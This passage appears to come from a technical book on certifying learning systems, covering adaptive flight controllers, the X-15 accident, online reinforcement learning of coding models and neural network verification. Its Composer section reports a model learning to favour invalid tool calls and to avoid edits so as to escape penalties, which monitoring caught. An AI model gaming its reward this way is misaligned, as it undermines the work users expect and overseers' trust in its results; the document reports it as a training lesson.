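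A certificate holds only for the network it was proved for, because it is a statement about f(x; θ) for one set of parameters θ, and a new training run produces another set. The new network will probably have nearly the same accuracy, but it will make different mistakes, and the proofs may fail for most of the images where they succeeded before. Evidence about one trained model therefore does not carry over to a retrained one, even if the code, data and accuracy are the same. An engineer can make claims about the training procedure as a whole, such as how many proofs a typical run yields, but needs several trained networks to support them. The theory of testing addresses how many networks are needed.

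The exception is a training run that reproduces the old parameters exactly. Summers and Dinneen could do this by fixing every seed and switching off the varying order of arithmetic in the GPU library, which made the library's operations about 15 per cent slower. The engineer can then compare the two sets of parameters bit by bit. The old evidence still applies if they are identical and the hardware and software that run the model have not changed, but the verifier has to start again if even one bit of the parameters differs.

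## What changes when a system keeps updating its parameters

When an engineer retrains a frozen model, the new parameters need new tests before anyone relies on them. A learning system gets new parameters while it is in use, sometimes many times a second. Two rules describe it, one for the output and one for the next set of parameters:

output(t) = f(x(t); θ(t))

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), data(t))

Here f is the network or controller, as before, and U is the learning rule. data(t) is whatever the system learns from at step t, such as a sensor reading and the value the system should have predicted. In a frozen model, U leaves θ unchanged.

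### One input, five outputs

A model with a single parameter is enough to show most of what follows. It predicts y as θx, then receives the true y and adjusts θ:

θ ← θ + 0.1 (y − θx) x

The bracket contains the prediction error, and 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameter. Large networks learn by the same kind of step.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 2. The model predicts 1, so the error is 1 and θ rises to 1.1. When the same example is repeated, the error is 0.9 and θ rises to 1.19. The table compares the model's prediction for x = 10 at that point with the predictions it would have made after other examples.

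| Examples (x, y), in order | θ | Output at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 2), (1, 2) | 1.19 | 11.9 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| (1, 2), (1, 0) | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| (1, 0), (1, 2) | 1.01 | 10.1 |

The last two rows contain the same two examples in a different order. When x is 1, the rule simplifies to θ ← 0.9θ + 0.1y, which is the water tank again, with θ as the level. At each example, a tenth of the water drains away and then a tenth of y is added. The latest y therefore contributes 0.1 of its value to θ, and the one before it contributes 0.09.

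### Whether a learning system is deterministic

Aircraft engineers call learning controllers "adaptive" and often "non-deterministic". *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, sets out to contrast adaptive systems with deterministic ones, as though a system could not be both. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) refers to the "high degrees of non-linearity and non-determinism" of adaptive systems.

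In the one-parameter model, anyone who knows the starting value and the examples can calculate θ by hand, so this claim is not literally true. More generally, applying U repeatedly gives θ(t) as a function of θ(0) and all the data so far. The output therefore depends only on θ(0), data(0), …, data(t−1) and x(t), plus the seed if U draws random numbers. The system is deterministic given its whole history, but nobody can reproduce its output from the present input alone.

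In a NASA talk, *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) considered it reasonable to require that a learning controller behave predictably when given the same initial conditions and input history. On this account, most controllers are deterministic, but the environment they learn from is not. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, agrees that engineers can in theory design adaptive control to be deterministic, for instance by starting from predetermined weights, but adds that in practice turbulence and noise introduce randomness.

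Turbulence disturbs an aircraft whether its autopilot is fixed or learning, but the effects can last longer when the autopilot learns. With a stable fixed controller, the aircraft settles after a gust and the controller is unchanged. A learning controller also updates its parameters using data from the gust. Suppose a faulty sensor reports y = 12 instead of 2 for the first example in the table. Then θ becomes 2.1 instead of 1.1, and the output at x = 10 is 21 instead of 11. After ten more examples at x = 1, about a third of that discrepancy remains.

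Jacklin also raised the problem of a controller that has to restart in flight. If the restart resets θ from 1.19 to 1, the model's output for the same input drops abruptly from 11.9 to 10. Restoring the last saved θ avoids this drop, but it also restores any bad value that made the restart necessary.

### Memory that changes the control law

Mathematically, none of this is special to learning, since θ is just another part of the state and the combined rule for the tank and θ never changes. Any program with memory can respond differently to the same input, as a bank's software does when two customers with different balances ask for the same withdrawal. Even ordinary industrial controllers keep a running total of past errors.

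The tank example shows why it still matters which quantity the controller stores. Suppose it stores an offset m and sets the pump to x = 10 + m + θ(100 − s), with θ fixed at 0.5. If m is 6, the level settles at 110 litres instead of 100, but its distance from 110 still shrinks to 0.4 of its previous value every minute. Other values of m change the level at which the tank settles, but not the rate at which it gets there. If the controller stores θ instead, a value of 0.5 still brings the level back to 100, but a value of 2 makes the swings grow, as before.

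The offset m is added as one more input, whereas θ multiplies the measurement and so determines how the controller responds to everything else. If the controller keeps updating m by adding up past errors, the engineer has to check that rule too, but one calculation covers all values of m. When the stored value sets the control law, as θ does, the result may differ for each value.

Gain scheduling, a common technique that Jacklin describes in the 2008 paper, lies in between. Engineers work out several sets of controller settings, or gains, in advance, and the flight computer selects one according to conditions such as airspeed and altitude. The control law changes during the flight, but only among settings already tested at the flight conditions they are meant for. Gain scheduling doesn't work for damage to the aircraft, because nobody can list every way a wing might break. Rushby, in *Certifying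 for the Unexpected*, treats adaptive systems as the extreme end of a continuum of techniques that delay when the final configuration of the flight software becomes known. The delay is a problem because, as Wilkinson and colleagues explain, safety assurance assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation.

Language models may soon make the distinction between frozen and learning systems even less clear. In a frozen chatbot, what a user says stays in the prompt. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes turning such information into changes to the weights. The base network stays fixed, but a smaller network generates adjustments to it from a summary that the system keeps updating during the session. An engineer might reasonably call this either a frozen model with an unusual memory or a learning system. In practice, people can read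 a prompt and delete a sentence from it, but they can't easily do the same with a change spread over many weights.

### Actions that select the training data

In the cases so far, the training examples came from outside the system and did not depend on the model's predictions. But a controller's actions affect what it measures next, so a learning controller partly determines its own training data.

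Suppose that x is always 1 and that y is the profit from some action, either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The system acts only if its predicted profit, θ, is at least 0.85, and it learns y only when it acts. If the first two profits are 0, θ falls to 0.81. The system then stops acting and gets no more data, so θ stays at 0.81 permanently, even though the average profit is 1. A luckier start only delays this, because θ can't exceed 2, nine zeros in a row always bring it below 0.85, and such a run is certain to occur eventually. An engineer who looked only at the recorded data would find nothing to contradict the low estimate. The usual remedy is to make the system occasionally act at random, so that it keeps getting data on actions whose predicted profit is low.

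Flight controllers have a related problem, which is that good control produces poor training data. According to Jacklin's 2008 paper, a controller that has removed the error between the desired and the measured state has almost nothing left to learn from, and what remains in the measurements is mostly sensor noise. The one-parameter rule shows how quickly the balance shifts. If the true value is θ*, so that y = θ*x + noise, each update moves θ by

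0.1x²(θ* − θ) + 0.1x · noise

At x = 1, both terms have the factor 0.1. At x = 0.1, the useful term is a hundred times smaller, but the noise term is only ten times smaller. A controller that keeps learning from tiny signals can therefore lose what it learned from large ones.

A learning controller's parameters can keep drifting while the aircraft seems to fly normally. In one of Nguyen's examples, a parameter grows without limit even though the disturbance and control signal are bounded. To counter drift, engineers can add a deliberate wobble to the controls, known as persistent excitation, or switch learning off while the error is small. The wobble makes flight less steady. Switching learning off is simple, but Jacklin regards such ad hoc measures as difficult to verify analytically.

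### Two coding models that learn from their users

The clearest public accounts of large models that learn from live use come from Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The version described here came out on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

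Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns. In a simplified version of their scheme, a suggestion that the user accepts earns a reward of 0.75, one that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it therefore pays only when p is above 25 per cent. Training shifts the parameters towards choices that earned more.

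The method requires data from the current model. Once an update changes the parameters, the recorded suggestions come from the old model, and the formula for the next update no longer strictly applies. Cursor therefore gave each new checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) to users and collected their reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

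Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there is no significant regression. In a comparison between groups of users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent.

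The same article reports two cases in which the loop between actions and data went wrong. Composer often has to call other software, for example to read a file, and the company at first discarded examples with invalid calls. An invalid call therefore avoided the penalty for a failed task, so training came to favour invalid calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall sharply, and they changed the reward.

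Comparing each release only with the one before could easily miss a slow decline of this kind. If each release made 0.5 per cent fewer edits than the last, and the tests allowed a drop of 1 per cent, every release would pass. After fifty releases, or about ten days, the number of edits would be down by 22 per cent. Also comparing each release with a fixed older model would reveal the trend.

Each Composer checkpoint stays fixed for the few hours that people use it, so the company can test exactly the parameters that users will get. A flight controller that updates many times a second leaves no time for such tests between updates. Five hours is enough for automatic tests but hardly for the review that an aircraft part goes through, although a bad suggestion in a code editor usually only wastes some of a programmer's time.

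### Forgetting

Training on new examples can break behaviour that was correct before, even if none of the new examples concern it. Suppose the right answer is 10 at x = 10 and 2 at x = 1. The one-parameter model starts with θ = 1, so it is right at x = 10. Twenty examples at x = 1 then raise θ to about 1.88. The prediction at x = 1 is now nearly right, but the prediction at x = 10 has risen from 10 to 18.8. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

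No single θ could have fitted both points, but extra parameters don't remove the problem. The line θ₁x + θ₂ can pass through both points exactly. If training starts at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and uses only examples at x = 1, both parameters rise by the same amount until they reach 1.5 and 0.5. The output at x = 10 then rises from 10 to 15.5, because the updates depend only on the error at x = 1. In a large network, most parameters affect the response to many different inputs, so training on one kind of input can change the response to others.

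Returning to x = 10 may not repair the damage either. One update multiplies the model's error at that input by 1 − 0.1x², which is −9, so a prediction that was 8.8 too high becomes 79 too low. The same learning rule is stable at x = 1, where the factor is 0.9. Errors shrink only while x lies between about −4.5 and 4.5, so an engineer can't judge whether a learning rule is stable without knowing what data it will receive. Some of the controllers that NASA flew also had instabilities, for more complicated reasons.

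A common defence against forgetting is to store some old examples and mix them into later training. But if a wing is damaged, data from before the damage no longer describe the aircraft accurately, and the controller should discount them as soon as possible. The engineer has to decide in advance how quickly old data should lose their influence, without knowing whether the next change in the data will come from a real change in the aircraft or an hour of unusual weather.

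### Replaying a run exactly

Replaying a frozen model takes its parameters, the input, and the same arithmetic and seeds. An investigator who wants to replay a learning system needs a much longer record:

- the starting parameters, and any other numbers that the learning rule stores, such as running averages of past updates;
- every input and every piece of training data, with the exact values that the system received, including faulty ones;
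- the order of these events, including whether each output came before or after a given update;
- the version of the code, the learning rate, and the state of any random number generator;
- every intervention, such as a restart or a period with learning switched off.

The order matters even for two examples, as the values 0.99 and 1.01 show. The investigator should also feed in the recorded inputs, not inputs from a simulated aircraft. In a simulation, any small difference in an action changes the next measurement, so the investigator would learn what the controller might have done rather than what it did.

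Keeping all the data a system learns from is practical for a small controller. One that updates 100 times a second, using 20 eight-byte numbers each time, produces about 58 megabytes of data an hour. A model like Composer learns from billions of tokens per cycle, much of it presumably other people's code, which a company may not want or be allowed to keep. The company can save every checkpoint instead. With the right checkpoint, an engineer can repeat what the model did on a given day, but can't retrace the updates that produced its parameters.

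The learning rule determines how exact the record has to be. At x = 1, each update of the one-parameter model shrinks any error in θ to nine tenths of its size. If the investigator starts the replay with θ wrong by 0.1, the error after a hundred examples is less than 0.000003. At x = 10, each update multiplies the error by nine, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 1 after seventeen updates.

### Chaos in learning rules

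The one-parameter model can't be chaotic when its examples come from outside, because its errors either shrink or grow without limit. A small change is enough to make it so. Let the model predict θ²x instead of θx, roughly as if the signal passed through two layers with the same weight. The gradient step, with learning rate η, is now

θ ← θ + 2ηθx(y − θ²x)

Suppose the model sees the same example, x = 1 and y = 1, repeatedly. If θ starts at 0.5 and η = 0.1, θ settles at 1 and the model predicts correctly. With the same start and η = 1, the update rule becomes θ ← 3θ − 2θ³, and the predictions run 0.25, 1.56, 0.02, 0.21, 1.41, 0.05 and so on, without settling.

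This is the same kind of chaos as in the logistic map. Writing θ as √2 cos φ turns 3θ − 2θ³ into −√2 cos 3φ, so each update triples the angle φ, whereas the logistic map doubled it. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to the size of the whole range in about 34 updates.

Something similar happens when real networks learn. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) tracked how fast small differences in a simple network's starting weights grew at various learning rates. At low rates, the differences didn't grow exponentially from any starting point tested. At high rates, they grew exponentially from virtually all starting points, at least for a while. Training reached 90 per cent accuracy soonest near the rate at which this sensitivity became universal. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) also emphasises this coincidence. Tuning a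 network for fast learning may therefore make its resulting parameters especially hard to predict. These networks learned from fixed datasets, so the result may not apply to a controller whose data depend on its actions.

When several systems learn from one another, each one's behaviour is part of the others' data. Consider commuters who choose between a main road and a side road, and who shift towards whichever was faster the day before. If p is the share on the main road, a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights update gives

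p ← p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(a(p − b)))

Both roads are equally fast when p = b. The number a measures how strongly the population reacts, and it rises with the learning rate and the number of drivers. Suppose b is 0.7 and half the drivers start on the main road. With a = 5, the share on that road goes from 50 per cent to 73, then to 70, and stays there. With a = 30, it goes from 50 per cent to 99.8, then to 5, then to almost 100. The balance at 70 per cent is stable only when a is below about 9.5.

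According to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), this model has repeating cycles and, when *a* is large enough, chaos. The complicated behaviour persisted when researchers gave drivers different learning rates or rates that adjust themselves. Discounting old data can prevent chaos under some conditions, making a learning system easier to predict.

Even chaotic learning can have stable long-run statistics, as the logistic map does. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) works these out for the two-road model. For some settings, one distribution describes how often each share of traffic occurs. For others, there are several distributions, or chaotic and periodic behaviour coexist, and the starting point determines which one a run ends up in. In those settings, a tester could measure the frequencies in one long run accurately and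 still be wrong about the next run if it began from a different starting point.

### Learning that can run any program

Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras have proved the most general results about how complicated learning can get. They study replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of the drivers' rule:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

Here xᵢ is the probability of choosing action i, the matrix A lists what each action earns against each opposing action, and xᵀAx is the average earnings. An action's probability rises while it earns more than the average.

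Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that for any smooth deterministic system in a suitable bounded region, any required precision and any finite stretch of time, there is a matrix A for which this learning process follows the system to that precision for that long. They also built a game with eleven actions whose learning dynamics exactly contain the Lorenz system, the three-equation weather model that made the "butterfly effect" famous.

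A learner has no regret if, in the long run, its average result is as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Replicator dynamics always meet this popular standard of success, even in the Lorenz game, where the learner's choices keep changing chaotically. An engineer can therefore infer very little about what a system will do at a particular moment from a proof that it performs well on average.

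A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that learning in games can carry out any computation. They started with a set of smooth equations on a 17-dimensional sphere, constructed earlier by Cardona and colleagues, that simulates a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. They then embedded these equations in the learning dynamics of a game. Each program and input corresponds to a starting point, and each possible result corresponds to a region. The learning process enters that region if and only if the program halts with that result.

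Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every starting point and region in this game whether learning will reach the region. Questions like "will these parameters ever become unsafe?" have the same form. Andrade and colleagues conclude that even whether a learning process approaches an equilibrium is undecidable in general, and that this casts doubt on equilibrium as a goal for learning algorithms.

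The theorem assumes continuous time, unlimited running time and exact real numbers, which no actual controller has, and its game is highly artificial. The researchers' only bound on the game's size is about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, though they expect that far fewer would do. For learning in discrete steps, they proved only that multiplicative weights can imitate any program whose halting can be settled within a fixed number of steps, provided the learning rate is small enough for that number. The imitation's error can grow exponentially with time, so their method doesn't extend to unlimited runs, and they left that case open.

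Discrete steps don't make learning simpler in general. A continuous system needs at least three dimensions for chaos (*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, 2026), but the commuter example and the θ² model, which update in discrete steps, can be chaotic with one variable. A digital controller has finitely many states, so if its inputs are fixed in advance, it must eventually repeat itself. In principle someone could follow it until it does, but a thousand 32-bit parameters have about 10⁹⁶³³ possible settings, so this is infeasible in practice.

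The theorem rules out a method that answers every such question about every learning system, but Andrade and colleagues note that it may not apply to particular games and learning rules. An engineer needs an answer for only one controller, and can choose a learning rule that makes the answer easy to find, such as one that keeps every parameter within fixed limits.

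## What happened when self-adjusting controllers flew

Since the late 1950s, engineers have flown controllers that change their own parameters. An aircraft's control surfaces have a strong effect in fast, dense air and a weak one in slow or thin air, so one fixed setting rarely suits a whole flight. Gain scheduling solves this with settings that engineers work out beforehand. An adaptive controller works them out in flight from how the aircraft responds, so in principle it can also cope with unforeseen damage.

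### A reference model and an update rule

In model-reference adaptive control, engineers write down how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot, and the controller adjusts its gains until the real aircraft responds in the same way. Let y be the roll rate, r the roll rate that the pilot asks for, and u the movement of the control surfaces. A simple example is

aircraft: dy/dt = −y + 2u

reference model: dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r

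The controller sets u = 1.5r − ky. With k = 1, the aircraft obeys exactly the same equation as the model. However, the engineer may not know how strongly the air damps the roll (the −y in the first equation), so the controller has to find k from the error e = y − yₘ:

dk/dt = γey

Here γ is the learning rate. If the aircraft rolls to the right faster than the model, e and y are both positive, so k rises and the controller damps the roll more.

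Stability under this rule has a short proof. Let V = e²/2 + (k − 1)²/γ, which is zero only if the aircraft matches the model and k is correct. The terms containing k cancel in the derivative of V, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never rises, so neither the error nor k can grow without limit, and for any bounded command the error shrinks to zero.

The cancellation works only if the equations are right, and real control surfaces don't move the instant a computer commands them. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed how much such neglected details can matter. The equations above use the numbers from its best-known example, which adds a lag of roughly an eighth of a second that the designer's model leaves out. Every positive k gives a stable aircraft without the lag, but with it the aircraft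 begins to oscillate by itself once k passes about 17.

Nothing in the update rule keeps k below 17. Suppose the pilot commands no roll, so that r and yₘ are 0. The rule becomes dk/dt = γy², which is never negative, so k can only rise. If vibration adds a fast ripple of ±0.1 to the sensor reading and γ is 1, k grows by about 0.005 per second. It rises from 1 to 17 in a little under an hour, and the pilot would notice nothing wrong for most of that time.

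Rohrs and colleagues attributed the problem to "infinite-gain operators", parts of the adaptive loop in which a disturbance of limited size can change the parameters without limit. Commands at certain frequencies can have the same effect. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the response in the example lags half a cycle behind the control signal, so the update rule can push k in the wrong direction. Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, also covers self-tuning controllers and other adaptive designs. When a journal published the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, an editor wrote that it had already provoked years of discussion.

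Engineers can switch learning off while the error is small, cap the parameters, or let them leak back towards a default value. Engineers later flew a newer design, called L1 adaptive control, on a small uncrewed aircraft, which remained stable when they deliberately injected dynamics that the controller's model left out.

### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, reaching more than six times the speed of sound and an altitude of 108 kilometres. Two of the three aircraft had fixed-gain controllers. From December 1961, the third had an adaptive system called the MH-96, built by Honeywell.

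The MH-96 had a reference model, but its update rule was cruder than the one above and had no stability proof. The controller multiplied the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's by a variable gain. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, up to the critical value at which the control loop starts to oscillate (17 in the example). The MH-96 was designed to keep the gain near that value. A filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where instability would first appear, and the gain rose when they were weaker than a set level and fell when they were stronger.

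The X-15's adaptive controller worked well for most of 65 flights. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally in most phases of flight, but the adaptive one was clearly better above the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a simulator, the adaptive controller kept the X-15 controllable even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown the aircraft without it.

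Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements could also push the gain too low, because they contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency. Very large signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain could climb too high. On two flights, this briefly left the pilot without roll control.

Both faults occurred on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams was flying. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

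| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft and fires its rocket. |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment starts an electrical disturbance that lasts almost three minutes. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings and exceeds the intended angles. The nose starts to drift to the right. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct manual control of the steering rockets. |
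| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to swing back and forth at their maximum speed. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain what the MH-96 was doing. In thin air, where the tail surfaces have little effect, small rockets steer the X-15. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the MH-96 switched the rockets on when its average gain reached 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent. The electrical noise kept driving the gain down, so the rockets were off for most of the time the X-15 was above the atmosphere, and no instrument showed Adams this.

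When Adams took over manually, he apparently misread an attitude display that he had switched to a special mode, and he turned the nose further off course. The aircraft was flying sideways when it entered the spin at about 73 kilometres.

During the spin, the violent motion and large commands saturated the electronics, and the gains rose to their maximum. They should have fallen again as the aircraft dropped into denser air, but the oscillation of the tail surfaces prevented this. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at an altitude of about 18 kilometres, killing him. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

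Accounts differ on how far the adaptive system was to blame. Barshi and colleagues consider the electrical disturbance the trigger and criticise managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment. Ground control had signs of trouble from 10:31:07 but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. They think the accident could very likely have been avoided if ground control had aborted the mission. They also conclude that the oscillations caused by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the system off when he took manual control.

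Thompson and Welsh blame the accident only partly on adaptation, since separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would also have prevented the final oscillation. But they add that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. They also say the system "functioned as designed". If so, checking that the MH-96 followed its specification would not have revealed the problem. Its designers had not considered this combination of noise, pilot commands and changing air density.

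### A modern controller for the same aircraft

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether the four decades of theory since the accident would have changed the outcome. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spinning dive and developed an oscillation in its gains, much as in the accident.

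They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had fixed settings for ten points along the planned flight path and an adaptive part on top. The adaptive part's update rule is a many-parameter version of dk/dt = γey, with an extra term that pulls the parameters back if they exceed a set limit. The rule also subtracts the error caused by a control surface reaching its limit of travel, so the controller doesn't adapt to error it can't correct. With the same 80 per cent loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as an undamaged one.

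Dydek and colleagues conclude that, with modern controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident". Their simulation doesn't support such a strong claim. It models a tail surface losing most of its effect, but in the technical accounts of the accident, noise lowered the gains and switched off the steering rockets. The simulation has no steering rockets, misread display or ground controllers, and it did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They also write that no flight-recorded data from the crash were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight in 1970. In the abstract of the journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they are more cautious, describing how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

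The experiment shows that the new design tolerates a severe fault that the old one could not. The new design's stability proof covers the aircraft's equations linearised around the planned flight path, so a spin at right angles to that path is well outside the proof's scope.

### A neural network on an F-15

NASA returned to adaptive flight control with the Intelligent Flight Control System, which it tested on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the system's neural network first learned in real time during flight in 2006. A conventional controller calculated the surface movements needed to follow a reference model, and the network added corrections when the aircraft failed to follow it.

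Bosworth, an engineer on the project, gives the rule for the network's weights W, which in slightly simplified notation is

dW/dt = −G(UB + L|U|W)

Here U is an error signal, B contains the network's inputs, G sets the learning rate, and L is a positive constant. The first term multiplies error by input, as in the roll example. The second pulls each weight back towards zero, more strongly as the weight grows. If the size of an input never exceeds 1 and L is 0.1, a weight that starts at zero can never exceed 10. The engineers also set fixed limits on the weights, and dead zones so that small errors caused no learning. These are defences against the kind of drift that took k to 17.

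In these tests, software imitated two kinds of damage to the F-15, which the engineers could test in a simulator beforehand. The first changed how strongly the canards (small wings near the nose) responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The second held one of the two tail surfaces, called stabilators, in a fixed position. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without adaptation, and rated how hard the F-15 was to control.

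The results differed between the two failures. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that adaptation improved the stability margins of the destabilised aircraft. A stability margin is how much the gain or delay in a control loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* reports that adaptation brought little or no overall improvement in the tests with the frozen stabilator. The adaptive system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make the motion worse. NASA later flew a redesigned adaptive controller that performed significantly better.

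Limits on the weights can stop them from growing without bound, but they don't guarantee that the aircraft will handle well with every permitted combination of weights. The pilot is also part of the feedback loop and adapts at the same time as the network. The engineers chose both failures in advance, so the tests provide little evidence of how the network would have responded to damage nobody had anticipated, and coping with such damage was a main reason for wanting the network.

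### What regulators would have needed

In the 2008 review of certification gaps, Jacklin found no agreed plan for certifying an adaptive flight controller. Engineers also lacked accepted methods for showing that a learning rule is stable and converges fast enough. They had no accepted measures of how well an adaptive controller should perform in abnormal conditions either. The F-15 tests illustrate this last gap. The team aimed for an improvement of one level on the pilots' rating scale with a simulated failure, but a target for one chosen failure is much easier to write than a requirement for every kind of damage.

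Stability margins are a standard way to show that a fixed controller can tolerate errors in its model. An adaptive controller changes its gains as it runs, so a margin measured at one moment may no longer apply afterwards. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, still describes practically meaningful margins for adaptive systems as an open problem. It offers a solution for one class of linear systems whose whole state the controller can measure.

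Burger and Jones (2011), in *Towards the certification of non-deterministic control systems for safety-critical applications*, write that the certification criteria of the time excluded non-deterministic controllers. They suggest using several independent controllers and monitoring them much as people monitor each other. This is an early version of the fallback controllers that engineers now propose for learning systems. Aviation authorities' rules still favour fixed models.

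### Machine learning on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and run experimental software. In December 2022, developers working for the US defence research agency DARPA uploaded AI agents to it, and DARPA (2023) announced that the agents had controlled a full-scale fighter. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. That month, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

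Unlike the F-15's network, these agents seem to have been a series of frozen models. According to Aerospace America, developers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. They also swapped agents from different companies during the flights. The parameters in use could therefore change in the air, but in the published descriptions this happened because people installed a new version, not because an agent learned from the flight.

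The base's account calls the agents "non-deterministic". If their parameters were fixed, "hard to predict" would probably be more accurate. As with Cursor's checkpoints, engineers could in principle test each version before anyone used it. The X-62A flights therefore provide good evidence of how fast a team can replace learned software on a fighter, but very little evidence about the safety of learning in flight.

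Two pilots were on board during the dogfights and never had to take over from the AI. That is encouraging, but there were only 21 flights, and the software kept changing, so later flights did not test the same agents as earlier ones. The third X-15 had completed 64 flights before its last, and NASA called its adaptive system's reliability excellent because there were only two persistent failures in the whole programme. The short losses of roll control had already shown the instability that later destroyed the aircraft, but not how noise, a spin and rapidly thickening air could combine to make it fatal.

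## Proving properties of fixed and changing neural networks

A flight test covers only what happens during the flight, whereas a certificate also covers cases nobody has tried. For a neural network f, it usually has this form:

for every input x in P, the output f(x) is in Q

P is the set of inputs that the engineer cares about, and Q is the set of acceptable outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its network receives five measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports "clear of conflict". The system's engineers required, among other things, that the network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For this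 requirement, a range for each measurement defines P, and Q is the set of outputs that recommend a turn.

P is much harder to write down for camera images because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore tend to define P as small neighbourhoods around the images they already have, and so prove only local robustness, the property measured in the earlier experiment with ten seeds. Such a proof does not cover photographs outside those neighbourhoods.

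### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest way to prove a certificate is interval bound propagation. Instead of running the network on one input, a program runs it on a whole range and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 2, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The program works through it in three steps:

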